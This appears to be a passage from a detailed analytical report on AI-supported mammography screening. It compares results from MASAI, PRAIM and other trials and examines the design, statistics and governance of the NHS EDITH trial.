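The types of cancer give mixed evidence on whether the extra detections were beneficial or overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 in situ. None of the extra in situ cancers was low-grade, the kind most often linked to overdiagnosis. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the other group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade 1, which usually grow slowly. A position paper from July 2026, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, treats the small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is too confident, because both early detection and overdiagnosis would increase the number of such tumours found.

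One possible weakness of AI-supported reading was in finding invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. It found 31 and ordinary reading found 40, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why 80.5% and 54.1% are not comparable

MASAI's sensitivity of 80.5% is not directly comparable with the 54.1% that Kelly and colleagues reported for Google's system, because the two studies counted different cancers. MASAI counted cancers found at the screening visit and interval cancers over about two years. Kelly and colleagues also counted next-round cancers, most of which every reader misses.

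Without the 789 next-round cancers, the NHS sample would have 1,212 cancers. NHS readers found 876 of these through the original visit, a sensitivity of 72%, which is close to the 73.8% for double reading in MASAI. Google's AI would have flagged 73% by the same count. The NHS and MASAI figures are still only roughly comparable, because interval cancers build up over three years in the NHS.

The 80.5% also describes a whole process, including radiologists and consensus meetings, while the 54.1% describes software whose flags nobody had reviewed. Kelly and colleagues measured the AI and the human readers against the same fixed list of cancers. In MASAI each group had its own list, and every extra cancer found at screening counted in both the numerator and the denominator, including any that would never have caused harm. If AI-supported reading had found its 338 cancers without preventing any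 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Most of the rise in sensitivity therefore reflects the extra cancers found at screening rather than a fall in interval cancers.

### PRAIM and the radiologists who chose

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* gives the full results of PRAIM, the German study in which radiologists often accepted the AI's rare warnings. The study followed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The sites used X-ray machines from five manufacturers, and 119 radiologists took part. Some of the authors work for Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software.

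Two radiologists read every examination, as is usual in Germany. Each could use either the normal software or Vara's viewer, which issued the warnings and also tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal". An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one reader submitted a report through Vara's viewer, and in 59% of that group only one reader did.

The radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before choosing which software to use. Some used Vara's viewer for the examinations tagged normal, which it could present one after another, then switched to the old software for the rest. They switched because the old software could enlarge all four images at once and made it easier to share notes at the consensus conference. Switching this way put too many healthy women in the AI group.

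An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. The AI tags 600 of 1,000 women as normal, and all six cancers are among the other 400. The radiologists use the AI viewer for the 600 and for half of the 400, including three of the women with cancer. The AI group has three cancers among 800 women, or 3.75 per 1,000, and the comparison group has three among 200, or 15 per 1,000. The detection rate with AI is a quarter of the rate without it, even if every radiologist reads equally well both ways.

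The researchers discovered the problem while collecting data and changed their analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag, and gave most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
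| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers found (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and 2.5% fewer recalls (from 6.5% fewer to 1.7% more). The adjustment increased the gain in detection, as expected from the bias described above. It changed the recall result more. Before adjustment, the AI group had 16% more recalls, even though more of its examinations carried the "normal" tag. Presumably the pairs of radiologists who recalled the most women also used the AI most often. The claim that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends entirely on the statistical model.

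The model passed several checks, including one with a made-up intervention that should have had no effect and had almost none. But it could correct only for the choice of radiologists and the tag. If a radiologist opened an examination in Vara's viewer, saw something suspicious and moved to the old software to report it, the model would not correct for the switch, and the AI would look worse than it was.

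The kinds of cancer detected are a bigger worry than the remaining bias. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance, and grade 3 invasive cancers, the most aggressive, fell from 0.8 to 0.6. In MASAI, by contrast, most of the extra cancers were invasive. PRAIM's researchers acknowledge the risk of overdiagnosis and plan to look at interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up.

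PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings, but the AI's "normal" tag seems to have made some readings quicker. The median reading took 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor a warning. Part of that difference would exist without AI, since clear-cut images take less time to read.

### Other studies in live screening

ScreenTrustCAD, the study whose panels recalled few of the women flagged only by AI, is the closest foreign equivalent to the AIMS proposal. *Large Mammography Study Suggests AI is Equivalent to Radiologists for Double Reading* (Hall, 2023) describes how 55,581 women had their mammograms read at a Swedish hospital between April 2021 and June 2022, with Lunit's software as an additional reader. The software and the two radiologists read independently, so the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have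 found. The main outcome was cancer found within three months of the mammogram (HealthDay, 2023).

Sossavi, Roy and Molière list the results for each combination in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026). The cancer counts are calculated from their rates.

| Readers | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 2.80% |
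| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 3.1% |
| AI alone | 246 | 1.55% |

AI and one radiologist found 11 more cancers than two radiologists, a gain of about 4%. The gain in the AIMS reader study was similar, at under 3% after arbitration. AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists with about half the recalls, but a panel of radiologists still decided on each of those recalls.

One weakness of ScreenTrustCAD is that both radiologists read every woman's images, so the panel could know that the second radiologist was suspicious even in cases that counted towards the pairing of AI with the first. A service that had removed the second radiologist would not have that information. The study also did not test whether removing a radiologist would cause cancers to be missed, a risk that MASAI did test.

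In South Korea, one radiologist reads each mammogram. In *The AI-STREAM Study*, specialist breast radiologists read the images of 24,543 women first without AI and then with it, and made the final recall decisions themselves. They found 123 cancers without AI and 140 with it, an increase of 13.8%, and the recall rate did not change significantly. In a separate simulation, less experienced general radiologists found 120 cancers with AI, almost as many as the specialists found without it.

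Radiologists might have found some of the 17 extra cancers by looking at the images a second time without AI. They may also read less carefully the first time if they know that AI will be used afterwards. The comparison is with a single reader, and a second human reader might have found some of the same cancers. The result is therefore little evidence of what AI would add in the NHS, where two readers already check every woman's images.

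Denmark and Spain provide before-and-after comparisons. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Danish screening rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women after AI came into routine use. False alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of women, and radiologists had a third less reading to do. In a Spanish study described by Hernström and colleagues, detection on ordinary mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 when two radiologists had AI support, and recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. Other things can change between periods, including the machines, the radiologists and the women who attend. The Danish figures are encouraging because detection rose while recalls fell, and a change in how cautious the radiologists were would not by itself produce both.

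*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that non-randomised studies of AI in practice found 22% more cancers on average (confidence interval 8% to 37%). The three randomised or paired trials found 13% more on average, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. The review points out that bias would produce this pattern of larger and more precise gains in the weaker designs, and it uses the randomised evidence as its main reference point. With only three trials, the true averages could also be the same.

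### Second reader, support or sorting

These studies used AI in different ways. AI can replace one reader, support human readers, or sort examinations by risk so that readers spend less effort on the least suspicious ones. MASAI combined risk sorting with reader support.

| Use of AI | Study | Cancers found | Recalls | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and support | MASAI | +29% | +8% (not significant) | −44% |
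| Support for two readers | PRAIM | +18% | −2.5% (not significant) | No planned reduction |
| Support for one reader | AI-STREAM | +14% | No significant change | No reduction |
| Second reader | ScreenTrustCAD | +4% | −4% | About half, before consensus |

The percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies used different software in different countries, and AI-STREAM's comparator is the easiest to improve on. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies with about a million examinations to compare the methods more systematically. AI as second reader found about as many cancers as ordinary reading (2% fewer, confidence interval from 8% fewer to 5% more), and its effect on recalls varied widely. Sorting also found about as many cancers, reduced recalls by 11% and cut initial readings by 44% to 70%. Support found 31% more cancers, but that figure comes from two studies and its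 confidence interval includes no gain.

The literature search ended in January 2024, before PRAIM and the full MASAI results were published. Of the 13 studies, 11 were neither prospective nor randomised, and most of those 11 simulated the use of AI on old records. In such simulations, a cancer that only the AI flagged often stays unconfirmed, which helps explain why the simulations found parity while the live studies found gains.

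Using AI both to sort scans and to support radiologists currently has the strongest evidence. It is the only approach tested in a randomised trial, MASAI, where it increased detection and reduced work. One likely reason is that it does not create many more disagreements to settle, because radiologists in MASAI saw the AI's marks while reading and could dismiss poor ones immediately. The AIMS reader study found that an AI that replaces a reader can create many more disagreements, and Sossavi and colleagues warn that replacing a second reader may simply shift the effort to arbitration.

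MASAI tested AI sorting and AI marks together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. Using two readers and AI marks for everyone might have found even more cancers, at a higher cost. Sorting without marks might have saved the same amount of work but found no extra cancers.

The method also gives up a protection that independent reading provides, since an AI that reads independently can't influence the first reader. In MASAI, most women had one radiologist, who knew that the software had rated the case low-risk. If the AI gave a visible cancer a low score, that score would also make the radiologist less likely to notice it. NHS readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues similarly missed cancers that the AI had not marked. The interval cancer result is reassuring about this danger for Transpara in Sweden, but each product needs its own test.

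#### Leaving the lowest scores unread

In MASAI, at least one person read every examination. Some researchers have considered leaving the lowest-scoring ones to the AI alone. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran Vara's software on about a million Norwegian examinations from 2004 to 2021. If no radiologist had read the 70% with the lowest scores, the programme would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers it found, or 1.8%. Its sensitivity, counting interval cancers, would have fallen from 76.7% to 75.3%. Some of the 107 were not subtle, since both radiologists had been at least moderately suspicious of 12 of them.

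The lowest-scoring 70% also contained 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers. Radiologists had missed those too, so the AI would have neither increased nor reduced the number missed. For three-dimensional mammograms, also from Norway, skipping about 70% of human readings would have left 2.7% of screen-detected cancers undetected, according to the editorial *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026).

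PRAIM's researchers calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. However, screening would have missed 20 cancers that the radiologists found among the 154,891 women with a normal tag, or about one in 7,700. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on trust, since a woman might reasonably mind that no person had looked at her images.

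### The record of older detection software

Earlier software was also meant to ease the work of reading mammograms. *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment* notes that American regulators approved the first computer-aided detection system in 1998. These programs marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check.

The best early evidence came from the NHS. *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (Fiona Gilbert and colleagues, 2008) compared one reader using this kind of software with two readers at three English centres. Among women whose films were read both ways, one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199. The recall rate was 3.9% with the software and 3.4% without. The software seemed able to replace the second reader, with a few more recalls.

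By then the software was spreading widely in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, analysed about 626,000 American examinations from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without the software. Their sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without. Among radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without, sensitivity was significantly lower with it.

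Gilbert and colleagues compared the software with a second reader, while Lehman and colleagues compared reading with the software to reading without it. Still, software that can replace a second reader should improve on a single reader's results, and in ordinary American practice it did not. Some radiologists may have learned to ignore the software's marks, because most were false. Others may have relied on the marks and looked less carefully elsewhere.

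Modern systems learn which features to look for from large numbers of labelled images, whereas people designed those features for the older programs. Modern systems also make far fewer false marks. They rank whole examinations well enough to sort them, and MASAI depended on this ranking.

Better software removes only part of the problem. The 2008 study was large, prospective and carefully designed, but its result did not hold for radiologists who worked in another country, under different rules, and for years rather than months. MASAI's 16 radiologists worked in one Swedish region for 20 months. Nobody knows how they or other radiologists will read mammograms after five years of using AI.

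### From Sweden to three-yearly screening

The NHS screens women less often than Sweden does, which could make early detection more valuable. In MASAI's comparison group, 1.76 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer within about two years, compared with 2.9 per 1,000 over a full three-year interval in the sample that Kelly and colleagues studied. A tumour missed at one screen might be caught at the next in Sweden but cause symptoms before the next in Britain, so finding it at the first screen would prevent an interval cancer only in Britain. But more of the interval cancers in a three-year gap start to grow after the screen, so no reader could have found them. The number of interval cancers avoided per 1,000 women might well be higher in the NHS, but the percentage reduction could be higher or lower than MASAI's 12%, which is itself uncertain.

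AI may find fewer extra cancers in the NHS than in Sweden, because British readers already recall more women and so may miss fewer visible cancers. The NHS recalls about 4% of women, while Swedish radiologists recalled 1.9% without AI. PRAIM's comparison group had a recall rate of 3.8%, close to the NHS rate, and its gain in detection was smaller than MASAI's and came mostly from in situ cancers. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

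MASAI also differed from NHS screening in its participants, machines and readers. Almost 38% of the women were under 50, when most British women have not yet been invited for screening. The trial recorded no data on ethnicity. Every image came from one model of GE machine, and GE makes about a third of NHS screening machines. All the readers were radiologists, while the NHS also relies on radiographers.

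The Scottish study of Mia is more relevant to the NHS, because the women and readers were in the British screening programme. De Vries and colleagues modelled 17 ways of using the AI there, and estimate that the main one would find 10.4% more cancers with almost the same number of recalls. But all the women had normal double reading, so the study only simulated the savings and any harm from removing a reader.

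MASAI also tested Transpara, in a workflow that Google's system does not currently support. Sorting requires a score that radiologists can see, and Google hides its scores. The London test suggests that speed would not be an obstacle. Google would still have to show that its scores rank British women well enough for most of them to be safe with one human reader. That would require data on interval cancers, which take three years to appear.

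## The EDITH trial and the NHS decision

In the EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), AI can change which NHS patients return for tests, and some women will have one human reader instead of two. Recruitment began on 23 November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of about 30 planned centres. Fiona Gilbert, a professor of radiology at Cambridge, and Sian Taylor-Phillips, a professor of population health at Warwick, lead the trial. Gilbert also led the 2008 NHS study of older detection software.

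The University of Warwick trial unit's web page, *EDITH*, gives the trial's target as 660,000 women, which news reports round up to nearly 700,000. That is about a tenth of the women England would screen in three years. The NIHR is funding the trial. *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* (2025), from the Department of Health and Social Care, puts the funding at £11 million. Cambridge's launch announcement put it at £10 million, according to Zhang's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026).

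### Three ways of reading

The trial randomises clinic days, so all women screened at a centre on the same day have their images read the same way. Each centre uses all three methods in equal proportions. The trial's ISRCTN entry describes the methods as follows.

| | Ordinary reading | AI as second reader | AI sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | Two | One | One if the AI rates the risk low, two if high |
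| When the AI is used | Never | After the human reader | Before the human readers, who can see its result |
| Sent to arbitration | By the usual rules | Disagreements | Disagreements, and every very high score |

The second-reader group tests the role that the AIMS studies proposed for Google's system. The sorting group resembles the MASAI trial. In every group a third reader or a panel arbitrates, and the AI cannot recall anyone unless a human agrees.

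According to the entry, at least two people make the final decisions about cancer in all groups. That cannot be true of every all-clear, because only one person has looked at a woman's images if the single human reader and the AI both clear her. It could be true of recalls, but only if a second person reviews the women whom the reader and the AI both flag for recall, and the entry lists only disagreements as going to arbitration. Whether a second person reviews these women could affect the results, because extra arbitration can reduce recalls by itself, as it probably did in the AIMS reader study.

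Women whose images the AI cannot read, such as those with breast implants, get two human readers but still count in the group their clinic day was assigned to. The result therefore fairly reflects what a whole service would gain, but a gain is harder to show. If the AI could not read 9% of cases, as in the AIMS reader study, it would have to find 1.1 extra cancers per 1,000 readable cases to raise the overall rate by one per 1,000.

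### One more cancer and two more recalls

The trial compares each AI group separately with ordinary reading on two main outcomes, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers want to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women with AI, a figure they took from MASAI's early results. They will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000, a limit they agreed with patient and public representatives.

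The recall limit is far stricter than the five-point margin in the AIMS papers, which would have allowed about 49 more false alarms per 1,000 women. Currently, about four women are recalled for each cancer found, so finding one more cancer at that ratio would mean about four more recalls. To meet both targets, the AI groups must find more cancers and avoid recalling some healthy women who would be recalled today.

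With 220,000 women in each group, and about nine cancers and 40 recalls per 1,000, the difference between two groups would be uncertain by roughly 0.6 cancers and 1.2 recalls per 1,000 either way. Grouping women by clinic day would widen this a little. An AI group would therefore pass on recalls only if it recalled fewer than about 0.8 extra women per 1,000. The AI group in MASAI recalled 1.5 extra per 1,000, and an AI group with the same result in EDITH would fail on recalls.

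The detection target looks difficult for AI as a second reader. In both the AIMS reader study and ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one of two readers with AI found about 0.2 more cancers per 1,000. The Scottish researchers who tested Mia estimated a 10.4% gain, close to the 11% that one extra cancer per 1,000 would represent at England's present detection rate. Sorting has better prospects, since MASAI's final gain was 1.4 per 1,000, though its starting detection rate was lower than England's.

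The entry also oddly defines the detection test's null hypothesis, which the trial has to disprove, as a difference of less than one cancer per 1,000. Taken literally, this means the trial would succeed only if it showed that the true gain was at least one per 1,000, which would require an observed gain of about 1.6 per 1,000, or nearly 18%. The statisticians will more likely test whether there is any gain and treat one per 1,000 as the size worth having, but the entry has no protocol or statistical analysis plan attached to confirm this.

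The NHS has set itself an easier test than superior detection. Zhang reports that it will change its practice only if evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as the present method. A trial could fail to show that AI improves detection and still meet that condition. If second-reader AI found exactly as many cancers as two human readers, EDITH could rule out a loss in detection of more than about 0.6 per 1,000, and ministers could reasonably adopt it for the time it saved. They would have to decide how large a possible loss to accept, preferably before seeing the results.

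### Is Google's system in the trial?

Four AI companies are taking part, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026), a summary of BBC reporting in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. The plan in early 2025 was for five products, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. Neither the registry entry nor the information for women names them.

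Google's system is probably not among the tools in EDITH, because the entry specifies approved tools and Google still called its system experimental in March 2026. If it is absent, a good result in EDITH would support using AI as a second reader but would not show that Google's software can fill that role.

Each centre uses one product, chosen at random. With four products, each would have about 55,000 women per group. The uncertainty in its detection rate would be about 1.1 cancers per 1,000 either way, which is more than the gain the trial is designed to detect. The main result will therefore be an average across the products, which could hide one weak product among three good ones.

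Near the end of the trial, a second study will run the participating companies' systems on stored mammograms from the trial to find out which works best with each make of X-ray machine, and for which groups of women. This is badly needed because scores in the Swiss study varied so much between machines. But the comparison could be biased, because each centre will have followed up some women flagged by the product it used, and will not have followed up women whom only rival products would have flagged. A product could therefore look better on images from the centres that used it than on images from elsewhere. Researchers could reduce this bias by comparing products on women from the ordinary reading group, where no AI influenced the recalls.

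Outside researchers can apply for the images and data after the trial, and according to the entry, no reasonable request will be refused. Google's AI system could presumably be tested on them later, with the usual limits of a test on past records.

### What EDITH takes from the AIMS studies

Gilbert has said that the AIMS work on arbitration would inform EDITH. That work came too late to shape the trial's basic design, which was registered in November 2025, four months before the papers appeared. The findings could still affect how centres train arbitrators, set thresholds and watch for an overload of cases.

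EDITH gives staff more practice with the AI than the arbitrators in the AIMS reader study had. When a centre joins, two people read the images as usual for a short period and may also consider the AI's result. This lets the readers get used to the AI and the team check that everything works.

The AI flagged too many cases in the first weeks of the London live test, but this affected no one because the clinical staff never saw its output. The same fault in EDITH could influence real recalls from the first day, though two readers could still dismiss the flags. Running the AI for a few weeks at each centre with its output hidden from staff would avoid that risk but delay the start.

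EDITH's sorting group also sends all women with very high scores to arbitration, even if the readers have cleared them. The arbitrators can therefore catch a high-scoring cancer that the readers missed, but they can also dismiss it. Warren and colleagues had suggested sending women with very high scores straight to the clinic, while MASAI left the decision to the radiologists reading the images.

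Unlike AIMS, the trial can show whether a flag that arbitrators accept leads to a diagnosis. Results for the flags they reject will take longer. The secondary outcomes include arbitration rates, AI failures, and cancers by size, type and grade, all of which bear on questions AIMS left open. The team will also study how performance is affected by the AI's threshold, the length of a reading batch and how long a reader has been working.

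### When the results will come

The BBC reported in early 2025 that the EDITH trial would begin that April. Its registry entry later listed a start date of 1 May 2026. Recruitment began more than 19 months after the first date.

The entry still lists November 2028 as the end of enrolment and July 2029 as the end of the study. But CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives a recruitment period of three years, which would run to late 2029. The later date seems more realistic, because finishing enrolment by November 2028 would require 30 centres to average 11,000 women a year each from the start, and only Cambridge was open when recruitment began.

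The first analysis will cover detection and recalls, before the interval cancers are known. The final analysis has to wait until every woman has had another screen or more than three years of follow-up, which will be the end of 2031 at the earliest and more probably late 2032 or later.

At 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women, each group would have about 640. If AI made no difference, the later results could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than about 12%, compared with 18% in MASAI, and would cover the NHS's three-year gap between screens. The next screening round should also help separate early diagnosis from overdiagnosis.

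Ministers may not want to wait six years. If they decide based on the first results, they will know how many extra cancers the AI found and how much work it saved, but will have to rely on MASAI for evidence that it does not miss more cancers. Deaths are not among the trial's listed outcomes at either stage.

### Who decides

A company needs medical device clearance to sell diagnostic software in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees the process. Clearance covers a stated purpose, so software cleared to help a radiologist is not automatically cleared to replace one. The NHS does not have to buy a product that has been cleared.

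Ministers decide whether to change screening, and the UK National Screening Committee advises them. The committee's general criteria for screening include high-quality randomised trials showing fewer deaths or less illness, benefits that outweigh the harms, and reasonable value for money. A new way of reading mammograms is a smaller change than a new programme, and none of the AI trials so far was designed to measure deaths, so the committee would have to judge AI largely by detection, recalls, interval cancers and cost.

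The committee has been cautious about this evidence before. A review it commissioned, published in 2021 and co-written by Taylor-Phillips, concluded that the studies then available were too weak to judge how accurate AI would be in a screening programme. EDITH collects most of the evidence that the review found missing, through its randomised groups, cost study and long follow-up.

NHS England, which runs the programme in England, would have to change the rule requiring two human readers and adapt its software. Its national clinical director for cancer, Peter Johnson, has urged every woman invited to EDITH to take part. The trial team will give its results to the government and the screening services, according to the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*.

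That sheet says centres may be in any of the four UK nations. All 21 centres named at registration are in England, and the summary in the Health Research Authority's *EDITH* mentions Scotland only as a possibility. The named centres include Oxford, Leicester and St George's in London, which are in areas that supplied old mammograms for AIMS.

EDITH is also meant to produce a method for monitoring AI after a national rollout. This will matter particularly for software updates, because recruitment and analysis take four years and the products on sale in 2030 will probably not be the versions tested. The committee may have to decide how much evidence an updated version needs, unless it requires a new trial for every update.

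### How far the hopes go

In February 2025, before the trial had started, the Department of Health and Social Care stated that the technology lets one specialist safely do work that now takes two, which is what EDITH is meant to test. The department added that success could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists to see more patients.

The reading time saved across England comes to only about 7 to 16 full-time posts, though it might be spread across hundreds of people. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but called the trial "not a quick fix", which was closer to the evidence. TechInformed reported that Katharine Halliday, a former president of the college, had warned in 2025 of "significant risks" as well as potential, and had said that algorithms must be accurate for diverse groups of patients.

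The trial's leaders emphasise different things. Gilbert told the BBC that there was a "huge shortfall" of radiologists while imaging examinations grew by 8% a year, and that more efficient reading would give specialists more time with patients. Taylor-Phillips stressed the risk of recalling women unnecessarily and of diagnosing mild disease that would never have caused symptoms. The health secretary, Yvette Cooper, spoke of "huge potential" but said trials were needed to ensure proper safeguards. Her department had been less cautious in 2025.

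Some of the AIMS researchers think AI is close to helping reduce deaths from breast cancer. That is plausible if AI finds dangerous cancers early enough to change the treatment, but the claim is based on inference and on models such as Hill and Roadevin's, not on counts of deaths.

If AI could find one more cancer per 1,000 women across England, each year's delay in adopting it would mean about 2,150 cancers found later or not at all. Many, though not all, of these cancers would be harmful. Anyone convinced by MASAI could fairly ask why most British women should wait until the end of the decade for a method that Swedish women had in 2021.

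The best argument for waiting is that MASAI tested one product in a screening programme unlike the NHS's, and the London test showed how quickly a system tuned on old images can go wrong. Older detection software also looked promising in Gilbert's 2008 study, then did worse than hoped in routine use in the United States. The case for waiting is stronger for AI used as a second reader, which has so far found few extra cancers, than for AI used to sort mammograms.

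### What women are told and what they think

Women learn about EDITH from a link in their screening invitation. They are included unless they opt out by phone, by email or at the appointment. They will not know which group they were in.

The information sheet clearly states that at least one NHS expert will look at every image, but it is less direct about what the AI replaces. It says that AI in the second-reader group looks for cancers the expert "might have missed", which sounds like an extra check. The registry entry describes the same group as "replacing the second reader with AI". A woman would have to read the sheet closely to work out that AI can replace the second expert, from its statement that images will be read either by two experts without AI or by at least one expert using it.

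The wording has become more careful in other ways. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026), dated 19 May, said that tests had found the AI as accurate as a human expert. The version now online says only that it is accurate. The May sheet also said that data would not leave the UK. The current version allows the AI companies to access the data from abroad, within a secure British system, to check that their products work, but not to keep it or use it for their own purposes.

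A woman who has registered for the national data opt-out may still have AI read her mammogram, although the trial will not collect her data. The London test excluded these women. EDITH takes this approach because it randomises whole clinic days, and the approach is defensible because the opt-out covers the use of records, not the method of care. But some of these women will probably assume that opting out also stops AI from reading their mammograms.

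Patient groups have mostly welcomed the research. When the government announced the trial, Gemma Peters, chief executive of Macmillan Cancer Support, called for using promising innovations like it while ensuring that everyone benefits. Shirley Essex, 70, whose cancer was found at a routine screen, told the BBC that she had no symptoms and that the mammogram had saved her life. Her experience is a good reason to value screening, but it is little evidence about who should read the images.

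Opt-out rates are a rough guide to what women think about AI in screening. They were low in the London and Scottish tests and lower still in MASAI, at fewer than two in 1,000. MASAI is the most relevant because most women in its AI group had only one human reader.

Low opt-out rates are weaker evidence of willingness than a survey in which women choose between methods. They count as willing both women who never opened the link and women who would prefer two human readers but did not want to object at the clinic. EDITH will count the women who opt out, ask for their reasons and interview a small number about whether AI in screening is acceptable. Asking women who stayed in whether they had realised that one person might be reading their mammogram instead of two would be more useful still.
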